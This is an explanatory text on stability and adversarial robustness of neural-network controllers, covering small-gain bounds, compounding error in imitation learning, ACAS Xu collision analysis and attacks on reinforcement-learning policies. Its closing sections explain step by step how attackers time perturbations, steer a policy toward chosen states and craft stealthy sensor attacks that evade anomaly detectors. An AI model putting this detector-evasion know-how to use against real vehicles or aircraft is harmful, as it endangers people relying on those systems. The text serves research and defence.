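A fixed error d₀ can cause a deviation of G·d₀. That deviation adds up to S·G·d₀ of new error, which causes more deviation, and so on. Each trip round the loop multiplies the error by at most S·G. If S·G is below 1, the contributions have a finite sum and the ultimate bound is

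G·d₀ / (1 − S·G)

This is the small-gain condition. A loop is stable if the gains of its parts multiply to less than 1. With d₀ = 0.1 and S = 0.3, the strong controller has S·G = 0.42, and its ultimate bound rises from 0.14 to 0.24. The weak controller has S·G = 1.5, so it does not meet the condition.

In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this result for linear plants steered by camera images. Their S is the slope of the perception error around the positions in the training data. The allowed slope is somewhat lower than 1/G, because the plant must also stay close enough to those positions for the slope to remain valid. Without that extra requirement, the limits in the scalar example are 1/1.4 = 0.71 for the strong controller and 1/5 = 0.2 for the weak one. A network that reads 30% low has a slope of 0.3, which is within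 the strong controller's limit but above the weak one's.

For some loops, the condition cannot be loosened. Dean and colleagues described a class of loops in which some error function with the limiting slope destroys stability. The scalar example behaves the same way, since underestimating by exactly 71% or 20% brings the multiplier to 1. Dean and colleagues also tested controllers that used dashboard images to follow a path in the driving simulator CARLA. Standard controllers, designed without the condition, drove the simulated vehicle away from the training positions until perception and control failed, while controllers designed with it kept the vehicle close to those positions.

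If the network is the controller itself, its Lipschitz constant L can serve as its gain. *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) gives the simplest stability condition. A network that adjusts a robot's commands keeps the loop stable if L < 1/γ, where γ is an upper limit on the robot's own gain. *Neural-ESO* (2026) derives an ultimate bound from a pair of small-gain inequalities that also contain the network's Lipschitz constant.

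An open-loop unstable plant has no finite gain, so the test cannot be used on it directly. Wang, Weng and Daniel therefore split the network's policy into a linear part, which stabilises the plant, and a remainder. In the scalar example, if the linear part is −0.7 times the measurement, it reduces the plant's multiplier to 0.5, and a persistent unit of extra action causes a deviation of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The remainder therefore needs a Lipschitz constant below 0.5. If the linear part is only −0.25 times the measurement, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.05, so the network's policy can barely deviate from its linear part.

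### Worst-case constants and local slopes

The small-gain test accounts for the size of an error but not its direction, so it sets the same limit for overestimates and underestimates. For the strong controller, that limit is 71%. The controller pushes harder when the network overestimates deviations, but it remains stable until the reading is 214% too large.

Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, measured the effect of this kind of simplification in a simulated spacecraft docking. They calculated upper bounds on how strongly disturbances in thrust could affect the craft's position and velocity. A full analysis, which tracked how the network's layers interact with the plant, gave 1.15. Small-gain tests gave bounds 56% to 83% higher, between 1.79 and 2.10, depending on the method of estimating the Lipschitz constant.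 But in separate tests, the full analysis ran out of memory on a laptop once the network had 80 layers of 50 units, and camera networks have far more units than that.

Even an exact Lipschitz constant can overstate the effect of a perception error, because it applies the network's steepest slope everywhere, even if the network is that steep only in one small region. For the cart-pole policy, Wang, Weng and Daniel certified errors of only 0.014 degrees using a Lipschitz constant. When they calculated the range of the network's outputs directly, they certified errors up to 5.3 times as large. The comparison favoured the Lipschitz method, because they had estimated the constant by sampling, which can make it too small but never too large.

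The worst-case constant S is the same whether the network's error keeps growing with the deviation or levels off. Suppose the network in the scalar example reads the deviation as 30% too small near the target, but its error levels off at 0.03 once the deviation reaches 0.1. The weak controller still fails the small-gain test with S = 0.3. The deviation grows by 2.5% per frame near the target, then levels off, and the plant settles 0.15 to one side of the target without diverging or returning to it.

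Whether a plant returns to its target after a small deviation depends on the slope of the network's output there. The usual check is to replace the plant and the network with their straight-line approximations at the target and see whether the deviation shrinks over time. In the example, it shrinks if 1.2 − 0.7k is below 1. A test of average accuracy can miss the problem because a small error can still have a steep slope.

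Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues found this in networks that controlled a simulated, unstable system with 64 state variables, resembling a simple fluid flow. They tested each network in 100 runs that started at the edge of the training region. Accuracy helped on average, but some plain networks with very accurate outputs still failed to stabilise the system. They then built networks with two new designs, which combine a standard linear controller with a learned correction so that the slope at the target is close to a known good one. All of these networks stabilised the system, including some with poor accuracy. Every network received the exact state instead of images, so the failures occurred without an attacker or a perception error.

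### What feedback can absorb

The example is a hard case because its plant is unstable. Suppose instead that deviations shrink by 20% per frame without control, so the plant's multiplier is 0.8 rather than 1.2. A persistent error of 0.1 then holds the plant at a deviation of 0.1k / (k + 0.2), which is 0.078 for the strong controller and 0.056 for the weak one. In the unstable plant, the deviation is 0.1k / (k − 0.2). As long as the controller does not overshoot, a persistent error therefore causes a deviation smaller than the error in the stable plant and larger than the error in the unstable one. Weakening the controller reduces this deviation in the stable plant but increases it in the unstable one.

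Inertia also limits the effect of a misreading. The lane-keeping car barely moves sideways in the tenth of a second before the next image, so the controller can steer back if the network reads the following images correctly. An error on a single photograph can't be corrected this way, which is the best argument that closed loops are safer than benchmark results suggest.

Engineers can also filter the estimates. Taking the median of the last three removes the error from a single bad frame if the other two are accurate, but not from two bad frames that err in the same direction. Averaging the last five spreads the error over five steps. In the stable plant with the weak controller, this cuts the peak effect of one bad frame from 0.025 to 0.013. But averaging doesn't reduce a constant error, because the average of five equal errors is the same error.

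Filtering also delays the information that reaches the controller, and delay matters more in an unstable plant. With the strong controller and the multiplier of 1.2, averaging over five frames reduces the peak effect of one bad frame only from 0.07 to 0.058. It also leaves the loop barely stable, so deviations swing from side to side and shrink by less than 1% per frame. Errors timed to match those swings could build up far beyond 0.14.

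### Delay, weak actuators and the time left

Any processing delay causes similar harm. If the strong controller acts on images one frame old, a constant error still holds the plant at 0.14, but errors that change direction at the right moments can drive it to 0.41. With images two frames old, the loop is unstable even when perception is perfect, and deviations grow by about 6% per frame. The weak controller remains stable with the same delay. A stronger controller is therefore a good way to handle persistent errors only if perception is fast enough.

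No controller can fully compensate for uncertain perception of an unstable plant. Suppose the plant is 0.1 to the left or 0.1 to the right of the target, and the attacker makes the network output zero in both cases. The controller has to take the same action in both. If deviations grow by 20% per frame, the two possible positions are 0.24 apart one frame later, so at least one is 0.12 or more from the target. With a delay of n frames, this unavoidable deviation rises to 0.1 × 1.2ⁿ⁺¹, or 0.25 for a four-frame delay. If deviations grow by 50% per frame, the same delay raises it to 0.76.

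*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) illustrates the limits of feedback control with a stick balanced on a hand. A short stick falls faster than a long one, so the same delay in seeing and reacting does more harm. Learning does not remove these limits. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) examines them in learned controllers for a simulated cart and pole, varying the camera noise and the point on the pole that the controller observes.

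Real actuators also have a maximum force. If the action in the example cannot exceed 0.06 in either direction, the controller can counter the plant's 20% growth only while the deviation is below 0.3. With the strong controller, a persistent error of 0.1 causes a deviation of at most 0.14, so the plant never reaches that limit. With the weak controller, the same error takes the plant past 0.3 in 18 frames, or 1.8 seconds at ten frames per second. The deviation then keeps growing even if the attack stops and the network reads every later image perfectly, because even the largest correct action is too weak to bring the plant back.

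A backup system or a human driver has to take over before that point. The 1.8 seconds include the time needed to notice that anything is wrong, while the network still underestimates the deviation. If the controller stops responding altogether, the deviation grows by 20% per frame and goes from 0.1 to 0.3 in just over six frames, which would give a person about 0.6 seconds.

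## Small errors that grow as the system leaves its training data

In the one-state example, the perception error never exceeded 0.1, however far the plant strayed. Trained networks rarely come with such a guarantee. They are most accurate on inputs similar to their training data, and their errors can move the plant into states that produce different inputs.

Suppose a network learns to steer by copying a careful driver, who keeps the car close to the lane centre in nearly all the recordings. A slight steering error then leaves the car 40 centimetres to one side. The network was trained on few images from that position, so its next error is likely to be larger and move the car further out. Researchers call this compounding error, and it can take the car off the road even though nobody has altered an image.

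### Inputs that depend on earlier outputs

A fixed test set cannot measure compounding error, because its images do not depend on the network's answers. Test scores predict future accuracy only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the test images. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) pointed out that a policy trained to imitate an expert breaks this condition, because it influences its own future inputs.

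They also proved a limit on the damage. Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states the expert visits, the task lasts T steps, and each step can cost at most 1. Until its first mistake, the policy sees only states that the expert would have reached too. After that it may be lost for the rest of the task, which costs at most T. The first mistake can come at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε each time, so the extra cost is at most

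T²ε

For a one-minute drive at ten images per second, T is 600. A policy that errs on one image in 10,000 would average 0.06 mistakes on a recording of an expert's drive, but the bound allows up to 36 when the policy is driving.

Some tasks come close to this. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. One wrong output makes all the following outputs wrong, until a second error cancels the first. With the same numbers, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 17 mistakes.

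### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

More demonstrations may not help, because an expert who makes no mistakes never shows how to recover from one. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in the video game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. The kart fell off about as often however many laps the human expert added. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The trained policy often got stuck against one because no demonstration included that position.

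Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. The policy then acts, and the expert gives the right action for every state the policy reached. DAgger adds these answers to the training data and trains again. In the kart game, the policy never fell off after 15 rounds of this.

The theory explains why DAgger helps. Let ε now be the error rate in the states the policy itself visits, and let u be the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is at most uTε. If the expert can always recover with an added cost of at most 5, the policy's total cost for the one-minute drive is at most 0.3 above the expert's, instead of 36. If recovery is impossible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout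 training, and using it on a real car requires letting a half-trained policy drive.

### Exponential growth in a stable plant

These bounds count mistakes, which makes sense when the action is to press a button or not. But a steering angle is continuous, and a network almost never reproduces the driver's angle exactly. It therefore errs at almost every step by this count, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. A useful bound for steering would instead limit how much small differences can grow.

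Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small errors may not stay small, even under conditions that look very safe. In their setting, a learner receives n demonstrations of H steps each. It doesn't know the system's equations and can't experiment on the system or ask the expert further questions. The expert's action is a smooth, deterministic function of the state.

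The plant is also exponentially stable, both without feedback and under the expert's control. If any two runs differ in their starting points or actions, the effect of each difference after k steps is at most Cρ^k times its original size, where C and ρ are constants and ρ < 1.

The theorem covers every learning algorithm that returns a "simple" policy, one whose action depends smoothly on the current state alone. The policy may add random noise, but the noise must not depend on the state. An ordinary network that outputs a single action fits this description. Let εₙ be the error that a good algorithm can reach on the expert's own states. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of problems in which, for any such algorithm, at least one problem has an execution error (the extra cost when the policy runs by itself) of at least

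c · min(1.05ᴴ · εₙ, 1/(ML²))

where c is a constant, L is the policy's Lipschitz constant and M limits how quickly its slope can change. At ten steps per second, a growth of 5% per step doubles the error every 1.4 seconds and multiplies it by about 130 in ten seconds. The growth stops at the second term, which is lower for policies that can change more sharply. A related theorem shows that large errors occur with at least a fixed probability, so a few freak runs do not account for the average.

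More demonstrations reduce εₙ, but they cannot easily offset the bound's exponential growth with the number of steps. If εₙ falls in proportion to 1/n, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the bound from rising doubles with every 14 extra steps.

### Two plants the learner cannot tell apart

The proof rests on a pair of plants that look the same in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. With one choice of the constants, each plant has a state made of two numbers, p and q, and they move as follows:

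Plant A: p′ = 1.25p + 0.375q + u₁ and q′ = −0.375p + 0.5q + u₂

Plant B: p′ = −0.9375p + 0.375q + u₁ and q′ = 0.5q + u₂

Here p′ and q′ are the values one step later, and u₁ and u₂ are the actions. Both plants return to zero without control. Each plant has its own expert, which in one step brings p to zero and halves q.

In these demonstrations, p is always zero. Both experts then choose u₁ = −0.375q and u₂ = 0, and both plants respond identically, so the learner cannot tell which plant it has. But if p were not zero, expert A would add −1.25p to u₁, while expert B would add +0.9375p.

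The learner's policy must react to p in some way, and because the policy is smooth, its reaction is roughly a constant times p when p is near zero. If the policy also copies the demonstrated response to q, each step multiplies p by the factors below. A deviation grows if the factor is above 1 or below −1.

| Policy's response to p | Factor in plant A | Factor in plant B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.25p, like expert A | 0 | −2.19 |
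| None | 1.25 | −0.94 |
| −0.156p, the best compromise | 1.09 | −1.09 |
| +0.9375p, like expert B | 2.19 | 0 |

The two factors always differ by 2.19, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. Whatever the learner chooses, p grows by at least 9% per step in one of the plants. (The 5% in the theorem leaves a margin.)

Copying an expert can destabilise a plant that is stable without any control. In plant A, p would grow by 25% per step on its own, but a rise in p lowers q, and the lower q then pulls p back. The expert's response to q cancels this pull, which is harmless because the expert also corrects p directly. A learner that copies only the visible half of the expert's behaviour, the response to q, cancels the pull without reliably replacing it. Taking no action would keep both plants stable, but it would be a poor imitation of the demonstrations.

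The construction creates the initial error needed for this growth by starting half of the runs in another region, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that the learner can only estimate. The expert moves from there exactly to zero, but the learner lands where p is roughly εₙ.

The argument assumes that the learner does not know the plant's equations. A learner who knew them could reject every policy that destabilises the plant, and engineers usually know a good deal about the machines they build. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that each algorithm fails on at least one problem in a specially constructed family, but it does not estimate how common such problems are among real robots.

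### Unstable plants

If the plant may be unstable without control, no type of policy guarantees that small errors stay small. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that every algorithm that learns only from expert demonstrations has some task on which its execution error is at least about 2ᴴεₙ, up to a fixed ceiling. This holds even for algorithms whose policies are random, abrupt or based on the whole history. An error of one in a million would reach that ceiling in about 20 steps.

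The expert's own control loop is still stable in these problems, so the demonstrations show no sign of instability. The proof requires the number of state variables to grow with the logarithm of the task's length. For a 100-step task, it requires at least 43 state variables.

This requirement matters because some policies can avoid the failure when there is only one unstable state. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation by either 1.2 or −1.2, and the learner doesn't know which. Any smooth response to the current state fails in one of the two cases. But a policy that alternates between subtracting and adding 1.2 times the deviation is safe in both. One of these actions brings the deviation to zero, and if the other comes first, it only multiplies the deviation by 2.4 before that happens. Choosing between the two actions at random also works in most runs, because each step has a 50% chance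 of eliminating the deviation. A third solution depends only on the current state but changes abruptly as the deviation shrinks.

### Ways out for the learner

Popular methods in robot learning resemble these tricks. A diffusion policy produces each action by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, so the randomness of its actions can vary with the state. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once, and the robot carries them all out before taking another observation.

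*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential growth when the plant is stable without feedback. In Plant A, for example, suppose the policy ignores p. If it chooses a new action at every step, p grows by 25% each time, because the policy keeps cancelling the pull from q. Within a chunk, the robot carries out actions planned for the original q, so the pull produced by p remains. According to the equations, p still grows by about 52% over an eight-step chunk, but it shrinks over chunks of 16 steps or more.

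Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses a target position and a fast, conventional controller moves the arm there. For plants that do not meet it, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations. The expert then has to correct small deviations, so the recordings include examples of those corrections. Unlike DAgger, this method does not require more input from the expert after the initial demonstrations.

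Simchowitz and colleagues had already proved that demonstrations with enough natural variety have a similar benefit. If the expert's states are spread smoothly in every direction, ordinary imitation with a smooth policy keeps errors from growing exponentially, even in a plant that is unstable without control. In the two-plant example, a few demonstrations with p away from zero would show which expert to copy.

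They also simulated a four-variable version of the stable construction, with 8,192 demonstrations and runs of up to 32 steps. As training went on, the ordinary network's error on held-out expert data fell, while its error when controlling the system rose. Diffusion policies did better, and chunks of four and eight actions reduced the error further. Over the longer runs, however, every learned policy did worse than random actions or no action at all, which began with larger errors that never built up. The researchers saw no exponential growth with chunking, although 32 steps contain only four chunks of eight. Since they designed this system to make imitation fail, the result confirms the mechanism but is weak evidence about ordinary robots.

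Researchers disagree about why chunking works in practice. The usual explanation, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes, is that fewer decisions leave fewer opportunities for errors to compound. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) disputes this. Its experiments include policies that make a new decision at every step but use an observation from several steps earlier. These policies make as many decisions as an ordinary policy but still perform about as well as chunking.

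*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested more directly whether errors grow, by following an action error from individual states of chunked imitation policies. The error clearly shrank from only a few states, and growth was common among the states where the measurement gave a clear answer. The rates depended on how long the researchers followed the error, because growth eventually levels off. These measurements show that errors can also grow outside specially constructed plants, but not that they grow exponentially throughout a task.

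### Collision avoidance that causes a collision

Running a policy many times can reveal compounding error, but it can also miss rare failures. Bak and Tran avoided missing them by searching backwards from the failures. They studied an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype's designers had computed a huge table of recommended turns, and researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in a thousandth of the space. Once a second, one of these networks receives the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft and recommends a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

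These networks became a standard test for methods that prove properties of neural networks. Most of the proofs concern single outputs, for example that the network will command a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such a proof doesn't show whether the aircraft will collide, because the turn may come too late or go the wrong way, and the network may change its recommendation a second later. Bak and Tran (2022) therefore analysed the networks and the moving aircraft together in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

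Backward reachability starts with every near mid-air collision, meaning every situation in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart. It divides these situations into small groups, 1.27 million of them in the first attempt. For each group and each possible last command, it calculates exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on those earlier situations and keeps only those in which they would have given that command. It repeats these steps, going back one second at a time. If no situations remain, no path leads to that group of collisions. If a path reaches back to a point where the aircraft are more than 18.5 kilometres apart and the system is not yet active, an encounter that starts there can end in a collision.

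Bak and Tran kept the number of cases finite by rounding positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. They then replayed each dangerous encounter without the rounding to check that it was real.

They made every assumption in the system's favour. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each command exactly and at once, the intruder flew straight, and both aircraft kept a constant speed. Even so, they usually found a real failure in less than a minute.

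In one encounter, an intruder approached at 339 metres per second while the protected aircraft flew at only 43. The networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. A longer range might solve that. In a more worrying encounter, the intruder came from behind at 335 metres per second, and the protected aircraft was already moving out of its path. Based on the speeds and bearings in the published trace, the two would have passed about 1.3 kilometres apart on their original courses. But the system ordered a right turn when the intruder was still 16.6 kilometres away, and kept the aircraft turning right for almost a minute, until the two were 77 metres apart.

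A third encounter ended badly after the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the aircraft, where its value jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

They could prove safety only for a narrower range of conditions, with the protected aircraft flying at 305 to 366 metres per second. The proof covers a version of the system that rounds its inputs, not the original networks. They found another real collision just below that speed range.

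Random testing makes the system look much safer. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters with the aircraft starting at the same height, an average of 17 were unsafe, or about one in 88,000. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07 per batch. The simulations also missed whole types of failure. In 150 million runs at the same height, the protected aircraft never flew faster than 138 metres per second in an unsafe encounter, but the backward search found an unsafe encounter at 269 metres per second.

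The traces do not show whether the networks copied the original table badly or the table was wrong, so compounding error is only one possible explanation for these collisions. The collisions still show that a network can pass tests on single outputs while the control loop around it fails.

### Errors that nobody chooses

These failures resemble adversarial examples because the harm comes from directions that average error does not measure, although nobody changed an input to make the output wrong. In the demonstrations from plants A and B, p was always zero, so a policy could respond to p in any way without getting a worse test score. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary had the same flaw, because the input it depended on hardly varied in the data.

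An attacker finds a harmful direction for a perturbation by following a gradient. In a feedback loop, an error can turn toward a harmful direction without an attacker, because each step enlarges the part of the error that lies in that direction while the rest fades. After enough steps, almost any initial error points that way. Random noise does little damage to a classifier, but it is enough to start this process. In the aircraft encounters, by contrast, the sensor readings were correct, and Bak and Tran chose the starting positions by searching for the worst case, much as an attacker searches for the worst perturbation.

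The proof for spread-out demonstrations uses an earlier result about the worst error a policy makes anywhere within a distance r of the expert's states. If that error is at most (1 − ρ)r/C, the plant stays within r of the expert's path. For example, if C is 1 and the expert's loop halves deviations at each step (ρ = 0.5), the plant stays within 0.1 of the path as long as the learned action differs from the expert's by at most 0.05 everywhere in that range. Like robust accuracy, this is a worst-case requirement over a small neighbourhood, but the neighbourhood consists of the plant's states instead of altered images. A low average error guarantees that the requirement is met only when the policy is smooth and the demonstrations cover all the directions in which the plant might stray.

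A loop that amplifies deviations in some direction also makes an attacker's work easier. With the compromise policy in plant A, a deviation of 0.001 grows to 0.1 in 52 steps, or about five seconds at ten steps per second. An attacker who causes the first deviation with a single altered image does not need to alter any more.

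## Attackers who plan over time and avoid detection

An attacker who can alter many images in a row has more chances to cause an error. The attacker can also wait until an error matters, push every error in the same direction, and rely partly on the plant's own motion to cause harm.

The earliest attacks on learned policies neither planned over time nor tried to avoid detection. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied FGSM separately to every frame of four Atari games. The policies had learned to play by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its weights to collect more reward, in this case game points. No frame has a correct label, so the researchers assumed that the policy's preferred action was right and perturbed the frame to make that action less likely. A change of at most 0.001 per pixel often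 cut the score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one 8-bit brightness step, so rounding would erase it, as with the panda. Perturbations computed on a different policy for the same game were less effective but still clearly lowered scores in most games.

### Choosing the moment

The one-state plant shows how much timing can matter. Its deviations grow by 20% per frame, and if the controller's action cannot exceed 0.06, no controller can bring the plant back once its deviation exceeds 0.3. Suppose the attacker can make the network misread the deviation by 0.1, but only once. If the plant is on target and has the weak controller (k = 0.25), the error has a small effect that fades. If a gust has pushed the deviation to 0.29, the plant would recover with a correct reading. But if the attacker lowers the reading to 0.19, the correction is too weak, the deviation grows to 0.3005, and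 the plant never recovers.

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) used the policy's output to choose when to attack. For each frame, they subtracted the probability of the least preferred action from that of the most preferred. In Pong, the difference is small while the ball is far away, because any movement will do, and large when the ball is about to reach the paddle. They altered a frame only if the difference passed a threshold, and chose a perturbation that made the policy take its least preferred action. In five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of time steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

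This rule is only a heuristic, since a policy can strongly prefer one action even when a mistake would be easy to correct. But finding the best set of frames to attack by trying every option is infeasible, because even 100 frames allow about 10³⁰ choices. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) instead timed its perturbations using the policy's value function, which estimates future reward. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) reports that an attack without access to the policy's weights completely defeated one policy for the game Breakout by perturbing 1% of frames.

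### Steering towards a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also tried to bring the game to a target state. They trained a network to predict future frames from a sequence of actions, then used it to compare 2,000 random sequences. They kept the 400 whose predicted outcomes came closest to the target, drew new sequences resembling those, and repeated the process. They then perturbed the current frame so that the policy would take the first action in the best sequence. After that, they planned again from whatever frame came next, which let them recover when a perturbation failed.

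This attack is a feedback loop, with the policy as its actuator. It reached the target within 40 steps more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. In the other two, enemies appear at random, and the predictions were less accurate. The targets were states that random play had reached from the same starting point, so the experiment doesn't show that attackers could cause any disaster they chose. However, a car's motion over the next few seconds is probably easier to predict than the enemies in an Atari game.

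### The attacker's own decision problem

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a common mathematical form for these attacks, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The state-adversarial version adds an adversary who shows the policy a state ŝ in place of the true state s. The adversary picks ŝ from an allowed set B(s), such as all states within a given distance of s. The policy chooses its action based on ŝ, but the plant's next state still depends on s and that action.

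If the policy is fixed, the total future reward under the worst possible adversary, V(s), satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[r + γV(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next true state, E the average over chance, and γ a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The term V(s′) is what separates planning from a series of one-frame attacks. The worst adversary may give up some immediate damage to reach a state from which much more damage is possible.

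An attack that changes each action as much as possible ignores that term. In the one-state plant with the weak controller, an error of 0.1 changes the action by 0.025 whether it points left or right, so this attack does not favor either direction. Errors of this size keep the plant within about 0.013 of the target if they alternate in direction, but leave it 0.5 away if they all point the same way.

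An attacker can also learn the worst adversary by reinforcement learning. From the attacker's side, a fixed policy and its plant form one environment, so the attacker can train a second network in that environment and reward it whenever the policy loses reward. The attacker needs to be able to run the policy but doesn't need its gradients. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained such adversaries against four simulated walking robots whose policies received state measurements instead of images. The table gives the average reward over 50 runs, with the same budget for every attack on a given robot.

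| Simulated robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change to each action | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |

The negative figures mean that the robot went the wrong way instead of just stopping. The comparison somewhat favours the learned adversary, because its figures are the lowest from several training settings. But an earlier attack that estimated future reward had the same advantage, and it left Ant with 268 and HalfCheetah with 489, which fall between the values in the last two columns. Looking further ahead therefore seems to account for much of the difference.

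Some of the weakness comes from the policy rather than the network. The 2021 paper includes an example without a neural network, in which a policy stored as a table moves through a small grid with a target and several traps. An adversary that can misreport the agent's position only as a neighbouring square still makes this policy walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy that remembers earlier observations avoids almost all of the damage.

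The 2020 paper had proved that a best policy based only on the current observation need not exist, because protecting one state can mean sacrificing another. It also gives an upper limit on the damage. The loss is at most

2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D

where R is the largest reward in one step and D the largest change that an allowed perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities. With γ = 0.99 this is about 19,800·R·D. No attack could cost more than 200R in total, so the limit tells a designer something only if D is below about 1%.

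Learned adversaries have kept improving. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) splits the attack between a learned "director", which picks which way to push the policy's action, and an "actor", which uses the gradient to find a perturbation that pushes it that way. In theory the best director produces the strongest possible attack, but according to the paper, training may not find that director in large environments. As with robust accuracy, a policy's measured reward under attack is therefore an upper bound on its worst-case reward.

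### What a detector can notice

These experiments measured lost reward, and the attacker had no alarm to avoid. Lin and colleagues argued that altering fewer frames makes detection less likely. That may be true if someone inspects the images, but it is not true if an anomaly detector uses a model of the plant's dynamics.

In the one-state plant, the detector receives the reading r = x + d, where x is the true deviation and d the perception error. It also knows the controller's action u, so it predicts that the next reading will be 1.2r + u. The difference between the next reading and this prediction is the residual. Apart from noise, it equals

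d(t + 1) − 1.2d(t)

Suppose gusts move the plant at random by about 0.01 per frame (one standard deviation) and perception is exact except when attacked. An error of 0.1 on a single frame produces a residual of 0.1 on that frame and −0.12 on the next, which are ten and twelve times the size of the noise. If the attacker holds the error at 0.1, the residual is 0.1 on the first frame and −0.02 on every later frame. A detector that adds up residuals would have clear evidence of the attack within a few frames, even if it missed the first jump.

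Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) note in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* that an existing detector easily caught an attack that misled a driving network with black lines painted on the road. They ask whether an attacker could avoid every possible detector, including those not yet designed.

A detector's true detection rate is the probability that it raises an alarm during an attack, and its false alarm rate is the probability that it raises one when there is no attack. A detector that always raises an alarm detects every attack but is useless, so detectors are judged by the difference between the two rates, which is zero for random guessing. An attack is ε-stealthy if no detector, at any time, has a true detection rate more than ε above its false alarm rate. (Here ε is a probability, not a perturbation budget.) With ε = 0.01, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would detect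 the attack at most 6% of the time.

Khazraei and colleagues prove stealth by comparing the probability distribution of everything the detector receives under attack with its distribution in normal operation. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. An attack is ε-stealthy if the divergence never exceeds ln(1/(1 − ε²)).

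### The false state

The residual formula shows the attacker what to do. If the error grows by exactly 20% per frame, the same rate as the plant's own deviations, then d(t + 1) − 1.2d(t) is zero. The readings then follow

r(t + 1) = 1.2r(t) + u(t)

plus the usual gusts, which is how the readings of a healthy plant behave. The controller acts on these readings and keeps them near zero. But the true deviation is r − d, and d keeps growing.

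Khazraei and colleagues call r the "fake state". In the lane-keeping car, it would be the position of an imaginary car that stays near the lane centre, and the attacker would supply the images that the imaginary car's camera would take. The controller corrects for every gust, because gusts move the imaginary car too, but it never corrects the distance between the imaginary car and the real one, so that distance grows as if there were no controller.

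In the one-state plant, only the first altered frame contains evidence of the attack. If the attacker starts with an error of 0.001, a tenth of the noise, no detector can have a true detection rate more than 4 percentage points above its false alarm rate, however long it runs. After 32 frames, the error has passed 0.3, and the true deviation has too, give or take the usual effect of gusts. Starting at 0.0001 instead lowers that limit to 0.4 points, and the attacker needs only 13 more frames to reach the same error.

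Noise is essential to this trick. Without any, a detector could predict each reading exactly and notice the smallest change.

Khazraei and Pajic (2022) proved a general version for nonlinear plants in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*. Their result has two conditions, which compare two runs that start in slightly different states but receive the same disturbances. First, the runs must approach each other exponentially when the controller acts on each run's own readings. Second, there must be starting states from which the runs move apart without limit when both plants receive the same sequence of actions. If a system meets both conditions, an attacker can make attacks as damaging and as hard to detect as they like.

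The attacker's calculation is harder in a nonlinear plant. If f gives the plant's next state without control and s is the gap between the true state and the false one, the gap has to follow

s(t + 1) = f(x(t)) − f(x(t) − s(t))

in the kind of plant that Khazraei and colleagues study, so the attacker needs a good estimate of the true state x. In a linear plant x cancels out, and the attacker can compute the whole sequence before the attack begins.

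### Why strong stabilisation does not protect

A system is more open to this attack if its plant diverges quickly without control. At 20% growth per frame, a gap of 0.001 takes 32 frames to reach 0.3, while at 50% it takes 15. A shorter attack is less likely to meet an unusual gust or a patch of sensor noise that upsets the attacker's calculations, so its probability of success in the theorem is higher.

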